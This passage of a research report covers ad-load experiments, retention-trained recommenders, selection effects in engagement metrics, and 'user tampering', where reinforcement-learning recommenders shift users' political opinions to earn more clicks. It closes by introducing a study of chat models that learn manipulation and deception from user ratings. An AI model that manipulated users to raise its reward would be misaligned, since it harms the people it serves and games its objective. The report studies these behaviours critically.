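People can also respond to advertising by ignoring it. Researchers at Google call this ads blindness, and the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. Both are hard to measure because showing more ads immediately changes the number of clicks, before users have learned anything. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and even small variations can hide the learned effect.

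Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, isolate the learned effect by ending each test with a period in which both groups see identical pages. If people who previously saw more ads click less often than the others during this period, their earlier experience must be the cause. This method is reliable, but it produces no result until the test is over.

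To follow the learning as it happens, the researchers also show the new version to a different random sample of users each day. These users normally see the old version, so they have had no time to adapt. On any given day, they see the same version as the long-term group, and

learned effect = click rate of the long-term group − click rate of that day's new sample

Google identified users by cookies and typically ran the treatment for about three months. In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had seen, approaching a new level roughly exponentially. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same research, measures quality by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

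Hohnhold and colleagues describe the long-term effects on smartphones as strong but give no figure. Google responded by cutting the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. In 2011 Google had also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, so that it ranks ads partly by their long-term effect on users.

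This research measures clicks on ads, so someone who ignores every ad but keeps searching still counts as an active user. Most of the effect probably comes from individual users changing their behavior, but a selection effect could also influence the comparison. If the people who dislike ads most stop using Google, the users left in the long-term group will be more willing to click, and the test will understate how much blindness the ads caused.

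### Hiding ads on Facebook

A more recent experiment did not need the platform's cooperation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded normal use for six weeks. It then hid most ads for some participants and, for others, replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for someone else. Two other groups served as controls.

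Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6% over the next six weeks. A 1% cut in ads therefore raised use by about 0.07% (own calculation), close to the long-run figure at Pandora. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook that found an effect of 0.094%. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that this experiment used a group of users whom Facebook had kept out of its other tests.

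The effect of hiding ads did not grow over 19 weeks, which seems to conflict with the slow response at Pandora. People may notice immediately when most ads disappear but take longer to notice one extra ad per hour. The experiment was also much shorter than the year Pandora's listeners took to adjust. Its participants were existing users who had agreed to take part in a study, so it provides little evidence about who would join or leave Facebook if it had fewer ads.

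Showing participants poorly matched ads had a larger effect than changing the number of ads. Participants who received other people's ads eventually spent 13% less time on Facebook. Like Google's findings, this suggests that a platform can increase engagement more by improving its ads than by removing them. The study had few participants, so its estimates are much less precise than Pandora's.

### Fewer listeners, more hours each

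Pandora's quarterly results show that its audience shrank slightly while its average use rose, a pattern that a selection effect can produce. The listener numbers and total hours below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Pandora losses hit 170m last year as listeners shrunk* and the company results reprinted in Hypebot's *P Is For Pathetic*. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Comparison | Active listeners (millions) | Total hours (billions) | Hours per active listener |
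|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, 2014 → 2015 | 81.5 → 81.1 | 5.20 → 5.37 | 63.8 → 66.2 |
| Third quarter, 2015 → 2016 | 78.1 → 77.9 | 5.14 → 5.40 | 65.8 → 69.3 |

The drop in listener numbers explains very little of the rise in average hours. If 400,000 people who hardly ever listened had left in 2015 and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.3 hours, but it rose by 2.4. By the same reasoning, the drop in listeners explains less than 0.2 hours of the 3.5-hour rise in the second comparison (own calculations). Total hours also grew in both cases, unlike in the 100-user example.

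But these are net figures, and the experiment shows that Pandora's audience turned over quickly. Suppose a fifth of its listeners left during 2015 and almost as many joined. If the newcomers listened for one hour a week more than the people they replaced, this would account for the whole rise in the average, even if nobody who stayed changed their habits (own calculation). To tell whether the rise came from turnover or from changed habits, one would need separate listening figures for leavers, newcomers and stayers, which company totals don't provide.

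Heavier advertising is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the experiment it reduced hours per active listener. Competition may have contributed. By late 2016, Pandora faced rival services from Spotify, Apple, Google and Amazon (Fortune, 2016). If Pandora's lighter users were the most likely to switch, average hours among those who stayed would have risen without any action by the company.

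The pattern seems to have continued. AdExchanger reported that in a later second quarter, probably in 2017, Pandora's active users fell while the average listener used the service on 26 days, up 10% from a year earlier. Pandora presented this as a sign that its remaining listeners were engaged. They may have been, but the average could also have risen because less active listeners left.

Pandora's revenue per thousand hours of ad-supported listening reached a record $75.65 in the last quarter of 2017, according to RAIN News' *Pandora Q4 earnings*. This average can rise because ads sell for more, because Pandora plays more ads per hour, or because listeners whom advertisers value less leave, and the published figure doesn't separate these causes.

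The satellite radio company SiriusXM completed its purchase of Pandora in February 2019. By the end of 2025, Pandora had 41.1 million monthly users, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Pandora Statistics and Facts*, a compilation of company figures. This is about half as many as in 2014. SiriusXM reported 9.94 billion hours of ad-supported listening for 2024, but the earlier totals also include subscribers' listening, so the average hours per user are not comparable.

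### No direct evidence of deliberate shedding

These experiments and company results do not show that any platform knowingly raised an average by losing users. Direct evidence might be an internal forecast or launch decision showing that a company expected to lose users and counted the resulting rise in an average as a benefit.

Platforms also have a commercial reason to avoid driving users away with ads. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, a profit-maximising platform shows fewer ads to users who are more sensitive to them or whose presence makes the service more valuable to others. Evidence from Facebook is consistent with platforms tailoring ad loads to individuals. About two thirds of the daily variation in participants' ad loads came from lasting differences between people, although this doesn't show that Facebook set those loads according to who was likely to leave.

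The lack of direct evidence is at most weak evidence that companies never shed users deliberately, because companies choose which experiments to publish and usually keep documents that would reveal such a decision confidential.

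## Recommenders trained to keep users

If a recommender can raise its score by losing users, one remedy is to score it on whether users come back. However, return visits are hard to train on, and published tests have found small or uncertain gains. Even when the score counts every user who leaves, a recommender can in principle still do best with recommendations that lose some users.

### Why return visits make poor training data

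Users click on a recommendation within seconds, but a service has to wait a month to learn whether they still use it a month later, and by then they have seen hundreds of other items. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations. Among people who used Pinterest at most one day a week, only about 4% went on to use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks.

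One approach is reinforcement learning, which trains a system on accumulated future reward. Cai and colleagues (2023) applied it to Kuaishou in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. They modelled recommendation as a Markov decision process, in which each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. According to Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, the method raised retention by 0.053% to 0.063% in live tests. If these are relative changes, they amount to about 600 extra people for every million who would have returned anyway (own calculation).

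The Pinterest team considers reinforcement learning hard to deploy, because it needs a lot of data and because a reward designed for the home feed may not suit search. The team instead looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later visits. It trained a model on about 1,000 candidate signals from a single day to predict which occasional users would become regulars. Given one user who became a regular and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65% to 70% of the time.

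For several signals, the correlation with becoming a regular user changed sign depending on how the team measured activity. When the team ranked each day's activity against the user's own history, the correlation was positive for both clicks and light engagement with many categories. But people who see more items also click more. Someone who usually clicks 10 items out of 100 and today clicks 15 out of 300 has made more clicks, but at half the usual rate. When the team divided by the number of items seen and subtracted the user's normal rate, the correlations for clicks and light engagement turned negative. Those for saving items, exploring related items and engaging deeply with several categories stayed positive. These correlations don't establish that encouraging people to save items would bring them back.

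Live tests gave the approach some support. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the visit raised weekly active users by 0.1%.

Another reward initially penalised items that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall home-feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed an unintended downward trend in retention and engagement among less regular users. These users tend to decide faster. Their chance of going on to save or click something rises after about half a second, compared with one second for regular users, so the penalty probably fell on items that suited them. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for this group, and the trends became positive for both groups. The paper doesn't give the size of the earlier decline.

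### Helping job seekers whom recruiters overlook

A more direct approach is to find the people most likely to leave and recommend in their favour. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested this on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform run from Tokyo. Recruiters there see a ranked list of candidates and can send messages to the ones they like. The existing system ranked candidates by

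chance of a match = chance that the recruiter writes × chance that the candidate replies

This concentrated attention on candidates who already had plenty of matches. Candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches had little effect on whether those with several stayed.

The new ranking gives a bonus to anyone who has recently received fewer than three messages:

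new score = old score + β × γⁿ

Here β is the full bonus and n is the number of times the candidate already appears near the top of recruiters' lists. The factor γ makes the bonus shrink as n grows. If γ were 0.5, a candidate near the top of two lists would get a quarter of the full bonus. The bonus applies only if the old score exceeds a minimum, because promoting a candidate to a recruiter who won't be interested does little good. The method therefore doesn't help candidates whom no recruiter is likely to want, even if they are close to leaving.

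The experiment ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters on each ranking. Ute and colleagues followed candidates who had logged in during the previous 28 days and appeared in a participating recruiter's list during the test. They counted a candidate as churned if the candidate didn't log in during the test. The control group had about 20,900 observations and the treatment group had about 20,400.

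An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of leaving under the new ranking. The intervals were calculated for this report from the published p-values.

| Candidates | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.957 | 0.90 to 1.01 |
| Seen only by recruiters on one ranking | 0.948 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| No messages before the test | 0.956 | 0.89 to 1.02 |
| 1–2 messages | 0.948 | 0.85 to 1.06 |
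| 3 or more messages | 1.015 | 0.82 to 1.26 |
| No appearances in lists before the test | 0.845 | 0.68 to 1.06 |
| 1–5 appearances | 0.903 | 0.80 to 1.02 |
| 6–20 appearances | 0.973 | 0.89 to 1.07 |
| 21 or more appearances | 1.013 | 0.91 to 1.13 |

If 30% of candidates would otherwise have left, the main estimate implies the share would fall to 29.1%, with an interval from 27.9% to 30.3% (own calculation). The estimates are lowest for the people the bonus was meant to help, but none is statistically significant, and the subgroups are too small to show that the effect differs between them.

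The design may have made the benefit look smaller than it was. More than two thirds of the candidates in each group also appeared in lists of the other kind (own calculation), so the same departure often counted in both groups. The new ranking also affected which candidates appeared in any list and so entered the analysis. It probably brought in more overlooked candidates, who were more likely to leave anyway. Ute and colleagues adjusted for 14 earlier characteristics, including messages and appearances, which should remove part of this bias.

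However, users counted as retained if they logged in at least once in four weeks, and a recruiter's message may prompt someone to log in once without giving them a lasting reason to stay. People may also leave a job site because they have found work.

Ute and colleagues found no evidence that promoting overlooked candidates annoyed recruiters. The share of companies that left differed by 0.6 percentage points under the new ranking (p = 0.77), but the data are also consistent with a rise of more than four points (own calculation). Total matches were 5.4% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

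### More return visits, less viewing

Engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. The ranking model of a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users treated every click as a sign of interest. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested versions that counted a click as a full success only if the user watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. They call the remaining clicks "tolerance", meaning that the user put up with some of the video without really wanting it. Two tests treated these clicks as failures and two treated them as weak successes. Each test lasted seven days and gave the new version to 80,000 users.

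| Test | Short views counted as | Next-day retention | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Failures | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| April–May 2024 | Failures | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| August 2024 | Weak successes | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| September 2024 | Weak successes | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Next-day retention is the share of one day's users who return the next day. The figures are averages over each week of testing, so they don't measure whether users were still there a week later. Daily results ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, and no single test's average is clearly different from zero. Across all 28 days, retention rose by about 0.5% (interval 0.1% to 0.9%) and viewing time fell by about 1.0% (0.3% to 1.8%). These estimates were calculated for this report, giving each day equal weight and treating the days as independent.

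A company that judged the change by viewing time would probably have rejected it. Zou and colleagues suggest that the lost viewing was mostly wasted time. This fits their surveys, in which people described frustration with videos that turned out not to interest them. But next-day retention can be distorted by a selection effect, because after the first day of a test the recommender has already influenced who is active. The published figures don't rule this out, but following the users present on the first day would.

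People who return may not be better off either. Zou and colleagues note that people also come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment that illustrates how return visits can fail to reflect benefit. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms commissioned 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random group of users, the recommender gave these clips a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

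During the campaign, late-night use in this group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The comparison covers 200,000 people who were active on the first day and includes them on every day of the campaign, so losing light users can't explain the increase. Total use remained about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

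Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's learning. They say the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and rarely showed it to them, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The clips produced new data, and the system then recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to games was about 4% larger than in the control group, while the share for celebrity entertainment was only 0.6% larger. The shift across categories supports the learning explanation, but part of it may reflect what people watch late at night.

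The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 18% of the treatment group saw a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, people who saw one because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use. The experiment measured hours, not retention, but this result would raise the score of a system rewarded for frequent or long visits, even though the campaign's stated aim was to get people to sleep.

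### When the best policy gives up on someone

A recommender may serve some users badly by design, even if it plans ahead and counts everyone who leaves. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, model a platform that knows what types of user exist but not which type it is serving. It recommends one category at a time. If the user likes the recommendation, the platform earns one point and recommends again. If not, the user leaves. The platform maximises the average number of likes per arriving user, so users who leave early count as much as those who stay.

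In the paper's example, half of users are type 1 and half are type 2. Type 1 users like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. Type 2 users like A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.81. A user who likes each recommendation with probability P gives P ÷ (1 − P) likes on average before leaving.

| Policy | Likes from type 1 | Likes from type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
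| Always A | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Always B | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Always recommending category A is the best policy, even though only 52.5% of users like the first recommendation, compared with 80% for category B, and nine tenths of type 2 users leave at once. Recommending A instead of B raises a type 1 user's chance of staying from 0.79 to 0.95, which adds 15 likes per type 1 user, while the platform loses only 4 likes per type 2 user. In Ma's model, too, extra quality retains more people where quality is already high.

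The platform can do better by giving up type 2 even when most users belong to it. Always recommending A earns more likes than always recommending B unless type 2 makes up more than 79% of arrivals (own calculation). The platform gives up type 2 because it can't tell the two types apart. If it could, it would recommend A to type 1 and B to type 2 and earn an average of 11.6 likes (own calculation). Better information would therefore protect type 2, while changing the objective from immediate likes to long-run likes would harm it. The model makes the harsh assumption that a single disliked item always ends the visit.

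*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models users who can return after leaving. A user's satisfaction is the sum of their past experiences, and higher satisfaction makes the next visit more likely. Content that earns more money may reduce satisfaction. If a user skipped the last visit, their chance of returning is multiplied by 1 − c, where c is called "friction". A lapsed user returns as readily as anyone else when c = 0 and never returns when c = 1.

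When a user's satisfaction has a limited number of levels and revenue and experience trade off linearly, the best policy takes one of two forms. The platform either brings satisfaction to some level and keeps it there, or in effect gives up on keeping the user, always showing the content that earns most and letting satisfaction fall without limit.

One of the paper's examples has three levels of user satisfaction. Dissatisfied users leave for good, lukewarm users continue with probability 0.60, and enthusiastic users continue with probability 0.99. Revenue in each period counts for 90% as much as revenue in the period before. Suppose a user starts out lukewarm and ordinary content earns 1 per visit. On the first visit, the platform can either give up 4 to make the user enthusiastic or take an extra 4 and lose the user. The total revenue from each option is as follows (own calculation).

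| Option | No friction | Full friction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user lukewarm | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Make the user enthusiastic | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Take the extra money and lose the user | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without friction, the platform leaves the user lukewarm, because users who leave will come back. With full friction, the platform earns more by making the user enthusiastic. Calvano and colleagues emphasise this result, in which friction lowers revenue but improves the user's experience. However, a small change can reverse the platform's choice. If the amount at stake on the first visit is 5 instead of 4, the platform with full friction chooses to lose the user, which earns it 6.0, rather than invest in them, which earns it 4.2 (own calculation).

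The main model in Calvano and colleagues' paper has a single user, so a user's rarity has no effect. They prove that the platform will keep the user's satisfaction above a given level most of the time if it can earn enough from that user. The amount required is smaller when the user's visits depend more strongly on satisfaction. Rarity matters in a second version, where the platform meets a series of users whose behaviour it doesn't know. The platform learns to do about as well as the best single policy for all of them together, and a rare type has little influence on which policy that is.

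### Retention rates that rise by themselves

An average retention rate also depends on which users are still being counted. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, 52.5% of users stay after the first recommendation of category A, 87% of those stay after the second, and 94% of those still left stay after the third (own calculation). The rate rises even though no user has become more loyal, because the users likely to leave went first and type 1 users make up a larger share of each remaining group.

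The demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described this sorting effect for death rates in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). Frail people die earlier, so the average death rate among survivors can fall even if each person's risk stays the same or rises. The marketing researchers Peter Fader and Bruce Hardie showed in *How to Project Customer Retention* (2007) that the same process can explain why a group of customers who joined together appears to grow more loyal over time.

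If each user's chance of staying is constant, the increase from one round to the next is

variance of the chance of staying ÷ average chance of staying

where both are calculated over the users present. Keinan and Ben-Porat use the same identity in a proof about how recommendations reveal a user's type. In the first round, it gives 0.181 ÷ 0.525, or 34 points, which is the rise from 52.5% to 87%. The more users differ, the more the average rises on its own.

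How easily a platform could exploit this depends on what it measures. In a steady state,

average churn = arrivals ÷ active users

If arrivals are fixed, average churn can fall only when the number of users rises, so retention is a better target than hours. In the earlier example, driving out light users raised average use but also raised churn.

This protection fails while the population is still changing. Suppose 60 easy-to-please users each have a 95% chance of staying another month and 40 hard-to-please users each have an 80% chance, so the average is 89%. If 30 of the hard-to-please users leave, the average among the remaining 70 users is 93% for the next month (own calculation). Retention drops sharply in the month they leave, but a team that starts measuring afterwards sees only the higher average.

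It also fails if the recommender affects who joins. Suppose a service gains ten loyal users a month, who each have a 5% monthly chance of leaving, and ten restless ones, who each have a 50% chance. The service settles at 220 users, with 91% monthly retention. If the recommender then makes the first session so unappealing to restless visitors that they never open an account, retention rises to 95% but the number of users falls to 200 (own calculation). Only a count that starts with every visitor, registered or not, would show the loss.

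## User tampering: changing the users who stay

A recommender that plans ahead can take into account that users may change as well as leave. If people's opinions respond to what they read, it may get more clicks later by changing those opinions now. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering. Their paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which first appeared in 2021, defines the idea with a causal diagram and demonstrates it in a simulation where nobody can leave. If users can leave, tampering may drive some of them away, but those who leave may be the ones whose opinions were hardest to change.

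### From recommendation to opinion to click

At each step, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning observes a state, usually a record of recent recommendations and clicks. It then picks an item, receives a reward such as one point for a click, and moves to a new state. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count. At 0.999, the value Kasirzadeh and Evans use, a click 30 steps away counts for 97% as much as a click now.

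Users with the same click history can differ in how likely they are to click on a new article. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent this hidden difference by a variable θ, which covers a user's opinions and interests.

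In their diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and a recommendation can reach the reward by two routes:

recommendation → user's response → reward

recommendation → hidden opinion → later response → later reward

Designers want the recommender to use the first route. The second exists whenever reading something can change what a person thinks, but the recommender has an incentive to use it only if some achievable change in opinion would raise its expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that tampering is learnable in that case.

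A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This excludes accidental influence, where the recommender would have made the same choices anyway, however much its users change.

### Why earlier remedies don't carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the standard used to judge it. For instance, a cleaning robot that learns its owner's standards from feedback might steer that feedback towards lower standards. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a news recommender poses a different problem. Its standard is fixed, since a click always earns a point, but the user, who is part of the recommender's environment, changes.

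Three of the remedies require the hidden variable to have no effect on the next state the system observes. A recommender can't meet this condition, because opinions affect clicks, and the state has to record clicks for the system to have anything to learn from.

A fourth remedy, which could work in principle, is to model each user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, not the clicks the recommender gets. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing the user. But someone who became interested in politics independently would keep getting the old mix of articles. To update the model safely, the platform would have to separate natural changes in preferences from those the recommender caused. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) addresses this problem.

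Initial preferences may also be a poor standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a man who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad of it afterwards. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them keeps him one.

### Thirty political articles

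In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
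| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but that chance can't exceed 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists don't change.

The recommender uses Q-learning, like one of the learners Krueger and colleagues tested. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it on users drawn at random from the five, then tested it on 10,000 sessions with each.

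For most of the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrists what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

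Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The simple rule involves no deliberate tampering, yet it earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They find this worrying because retraining produced a tampering policy every time.

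But the simple rule also benefits from polarisation. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the chance of a click by 1.1, a figure chosen here for illustration. The ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, which would raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.55 (own calculation). A cleaner test would follow the paper's definition and train the same learner on users whose opinions can't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report such a test, although the centrist user serves as a partial control.

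With the same factor of 1.1, a recommender that already knew it had a strong left user could expect 12 clicks from 30 left-wing articles. If it showed seven right-wing articles first, it could expect 18 (own calculation). Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. It should therefore learn to tamper whenever the assumed opinion rule makes tampering the best policy, so the result depends heavily on that rule.

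The rule has some empirical support. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, also cites a 2021 experiment by Levy in which exposure to opposing news outlets on Facebook reduced hostility towards the other side. The two findings may be compatible, since people can become less hostile to their opponents without moving closer to their views.

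### Adding dissatisfaction and departure

Sparr's master's thesis, inspired by the 2021 version of the paper, simulates users who can leave. Each user has an opinion between −1 (left) and +1 (right), and articles come in seven categories from far left to far right. A user's opinion moves towards articles close to it and away from distant ones. The effect is stronger on users who have clicked more.

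A user's satisfaction starts at 1, rises by a few per cent with each click and falls by a few per cent with each ignored article. Once it falls below a threshold, the user may leave, and the risk grows as satisfaction drops further. When Sparr recommended articles at random, users began to leave after about 30 recommendations, and all had left by about 80.

Sparr then compared five recommenders on the same 1,000 users, with at most 500 recommendations per user. Three were trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each choice. The last column is this report's estimate, based on the assumptions that leavers received 50 recommendations on average and that the click rate covers all recommendations.

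| Recommender | Click rate | Share who left | Clicks per starting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% | 9 |
| Simple rule: explore, then repeat the best category | 61% | 20% | 250 |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% | 260 |
| Trained only on clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 59% | 18% | 247 |
| Trained only on clicks on centrist and near-centrist articles | 51% | 23% | 202 |

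The recommender trained on all clicks also lost a point of reward whenever a user left. It did not learn to push people to the extremes, probably because in Sparr's model the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's opinion. A moderate who sees moderate articles clicks about as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones, so a recommender with articles of every kind gains little by changing anyone's opinion. Tampering benefits the platform only if the changed user is worth more to it than the original one, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, where polarised users click more.

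This recommender did neglect users with extreme views, though. It showed almost no far-left or far-right articles and treated extreme users like ordinary left-wing and right-wing ones. The extreme users clicked less and left more often. Only about 7% of users start at the extremes (own calculation from Sparr's distribution), so serving them badly had little effect on average engagement. By the end there were no far-right users. Some may have left and others may have become more moderate, so the change in the audience's opinions mixes a selection effect with a within-user effect.

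The recommender rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles did manipulate users. For those with mild leanings, it started with articles that matched their views, which made them more engaged and so easier to influence, and then moved on to extreme ones. About half of the centrist users left, and it moved most of the remaining centrists to one extreme or the other. Centrists make up only about 15% of the starting users (own calculation), so the overall figure of 18% doesn't show how large a share of them left.

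The extra departures are weak evidence of a deterrent, though Sparr considers them a strong argument against deploying such a system. With 1,000 users in each group, chance could explain the gap between 15% and 18% (own calculation), and the simple rule lost more people than the polarising recommender did.

### When leaving restrains tampering

The strong left user from the first simulation can show how much a risk of departure matters. Suppose the recommender shows seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones. Suppose also that each right-wing article multiplies the chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1 and drives away a fixed share of the users still present (own calculation).

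| Policy | Users who stay | Clicks per starting user | Clicks per user who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right-wing articles | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Seven, and nobody leaves | 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Seven, and each drives away 5% | 70% | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Seven, and each drives away 10% | 48% | 8.8 | 18.0 |

A recommender that counts clicks per starting user gains nothing by showing even one right-wing article once each such article drives away more than about 7% of users. If it counts clicks per remaining user, the risk that users will leave does not restrain it. In the last row, total clicks fall by 27% while the average among users who stay rises by half.

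Departures also restrain tampering less if they come mainly from people whose opinions wouldn't have changed. Suppose that 70 of 100 strong left users respond as before and never leave. The other 30 have firm opinions, and each right-wing article drives away a fifth of those who remain. After seven such articles, about 24 of the 30 have left, and the share of users with firm opinions has fallen from 30% to about 8%. Even with every departure counted as a loss, tampering raises total clicks by about a tenth, from 1,200 to about 1,330, because the other 70 users click much more (own calculation).

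People can also resist by using a service less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who starts out firmly against a proposal and keeps receiving articles in favour of it. If the user always clicks, their opinion drifts towards the articles and settles between the two positions, but if they gradually reduce their use, their opinion returns to where it started. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users report choosing what to consume strategically, which suggests that some people behave this way. Someone who cuts down but keeps visiting still counts as an active user, so this lowers average use, whereas leaving altogether can raise it.

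### How far ahead recommenders plan

Tampering requires a recommender that optimizes for later rewards, and many deployed systems don't. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes ranking by predicted short-term engagement as common in the industry. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), which reports work at Spotify, says that reinforcement learning in recommenders often covers only a very short session. *RecoMind* (2025), for example, describes a system that plans within a session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, the system raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% compared with a one-step policy.

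Using reinforcement learning also does not imply long-range planning. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and updates itself daily using rewards based on click rates. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one version of its system, trained using a model of user preferences, improved some offline scores but had no significant effect on engagement.

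Some platforms optimise over longer periods. The Spotify team adjusted one component of its recommender for outcomes over months by predicting which items would become part of a listener's habits. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a system at Kuaishou that optimises for the whole future relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, it raised weekly retention by 0.021% and average watch time by 0.131%. We can't tell from these figures whether the service improved or users' tastes changed.

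The weaker the influence, the longer the planning horizon that tampering needs. In the example of the strong left user, each right-wing article immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. If it raises the chance of later clicks by a tenth, eight more articles make up the loss, and these could fit within a single session. If it raises the chance by only a hundredth, the recommender needs more than 75 further articles, and the change in opinion has to last that long (own calculations). Weak influence is also hard to learn from. The Spotify team found that estimates based on everything a user does over the long term were too noisy to be useful compared with the alternatives.

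However, a shorter horizon doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait can be the best choice for a recommender that looks only one step ahead, because users lose trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile for the recommender, such as encouraging addictive use.

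In another of their examples, leaving a user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward turns negative. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. Lengthening or shortening the horizon can therefore either create or remove the incentive to influence the user.

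Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often unclear whether a system is truly myopic. If engineers keep whichever versions of a one-step recommender do best over several months, that selection can favour long-term influence, as the copying did on Krueger and colleagues' news site.

Recommenders can also change people without any incentive to do so. The simple rule in Sparr's simulation repeats whatever category a user has clicked most, without planning ahead, yet it moved users' opinions into seven narrow bands. This isn't tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

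### Chat assistants trained on approval

Similar incentives can arise when companies train chat assistants on their users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they cite Kasirzadeh and Evans. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

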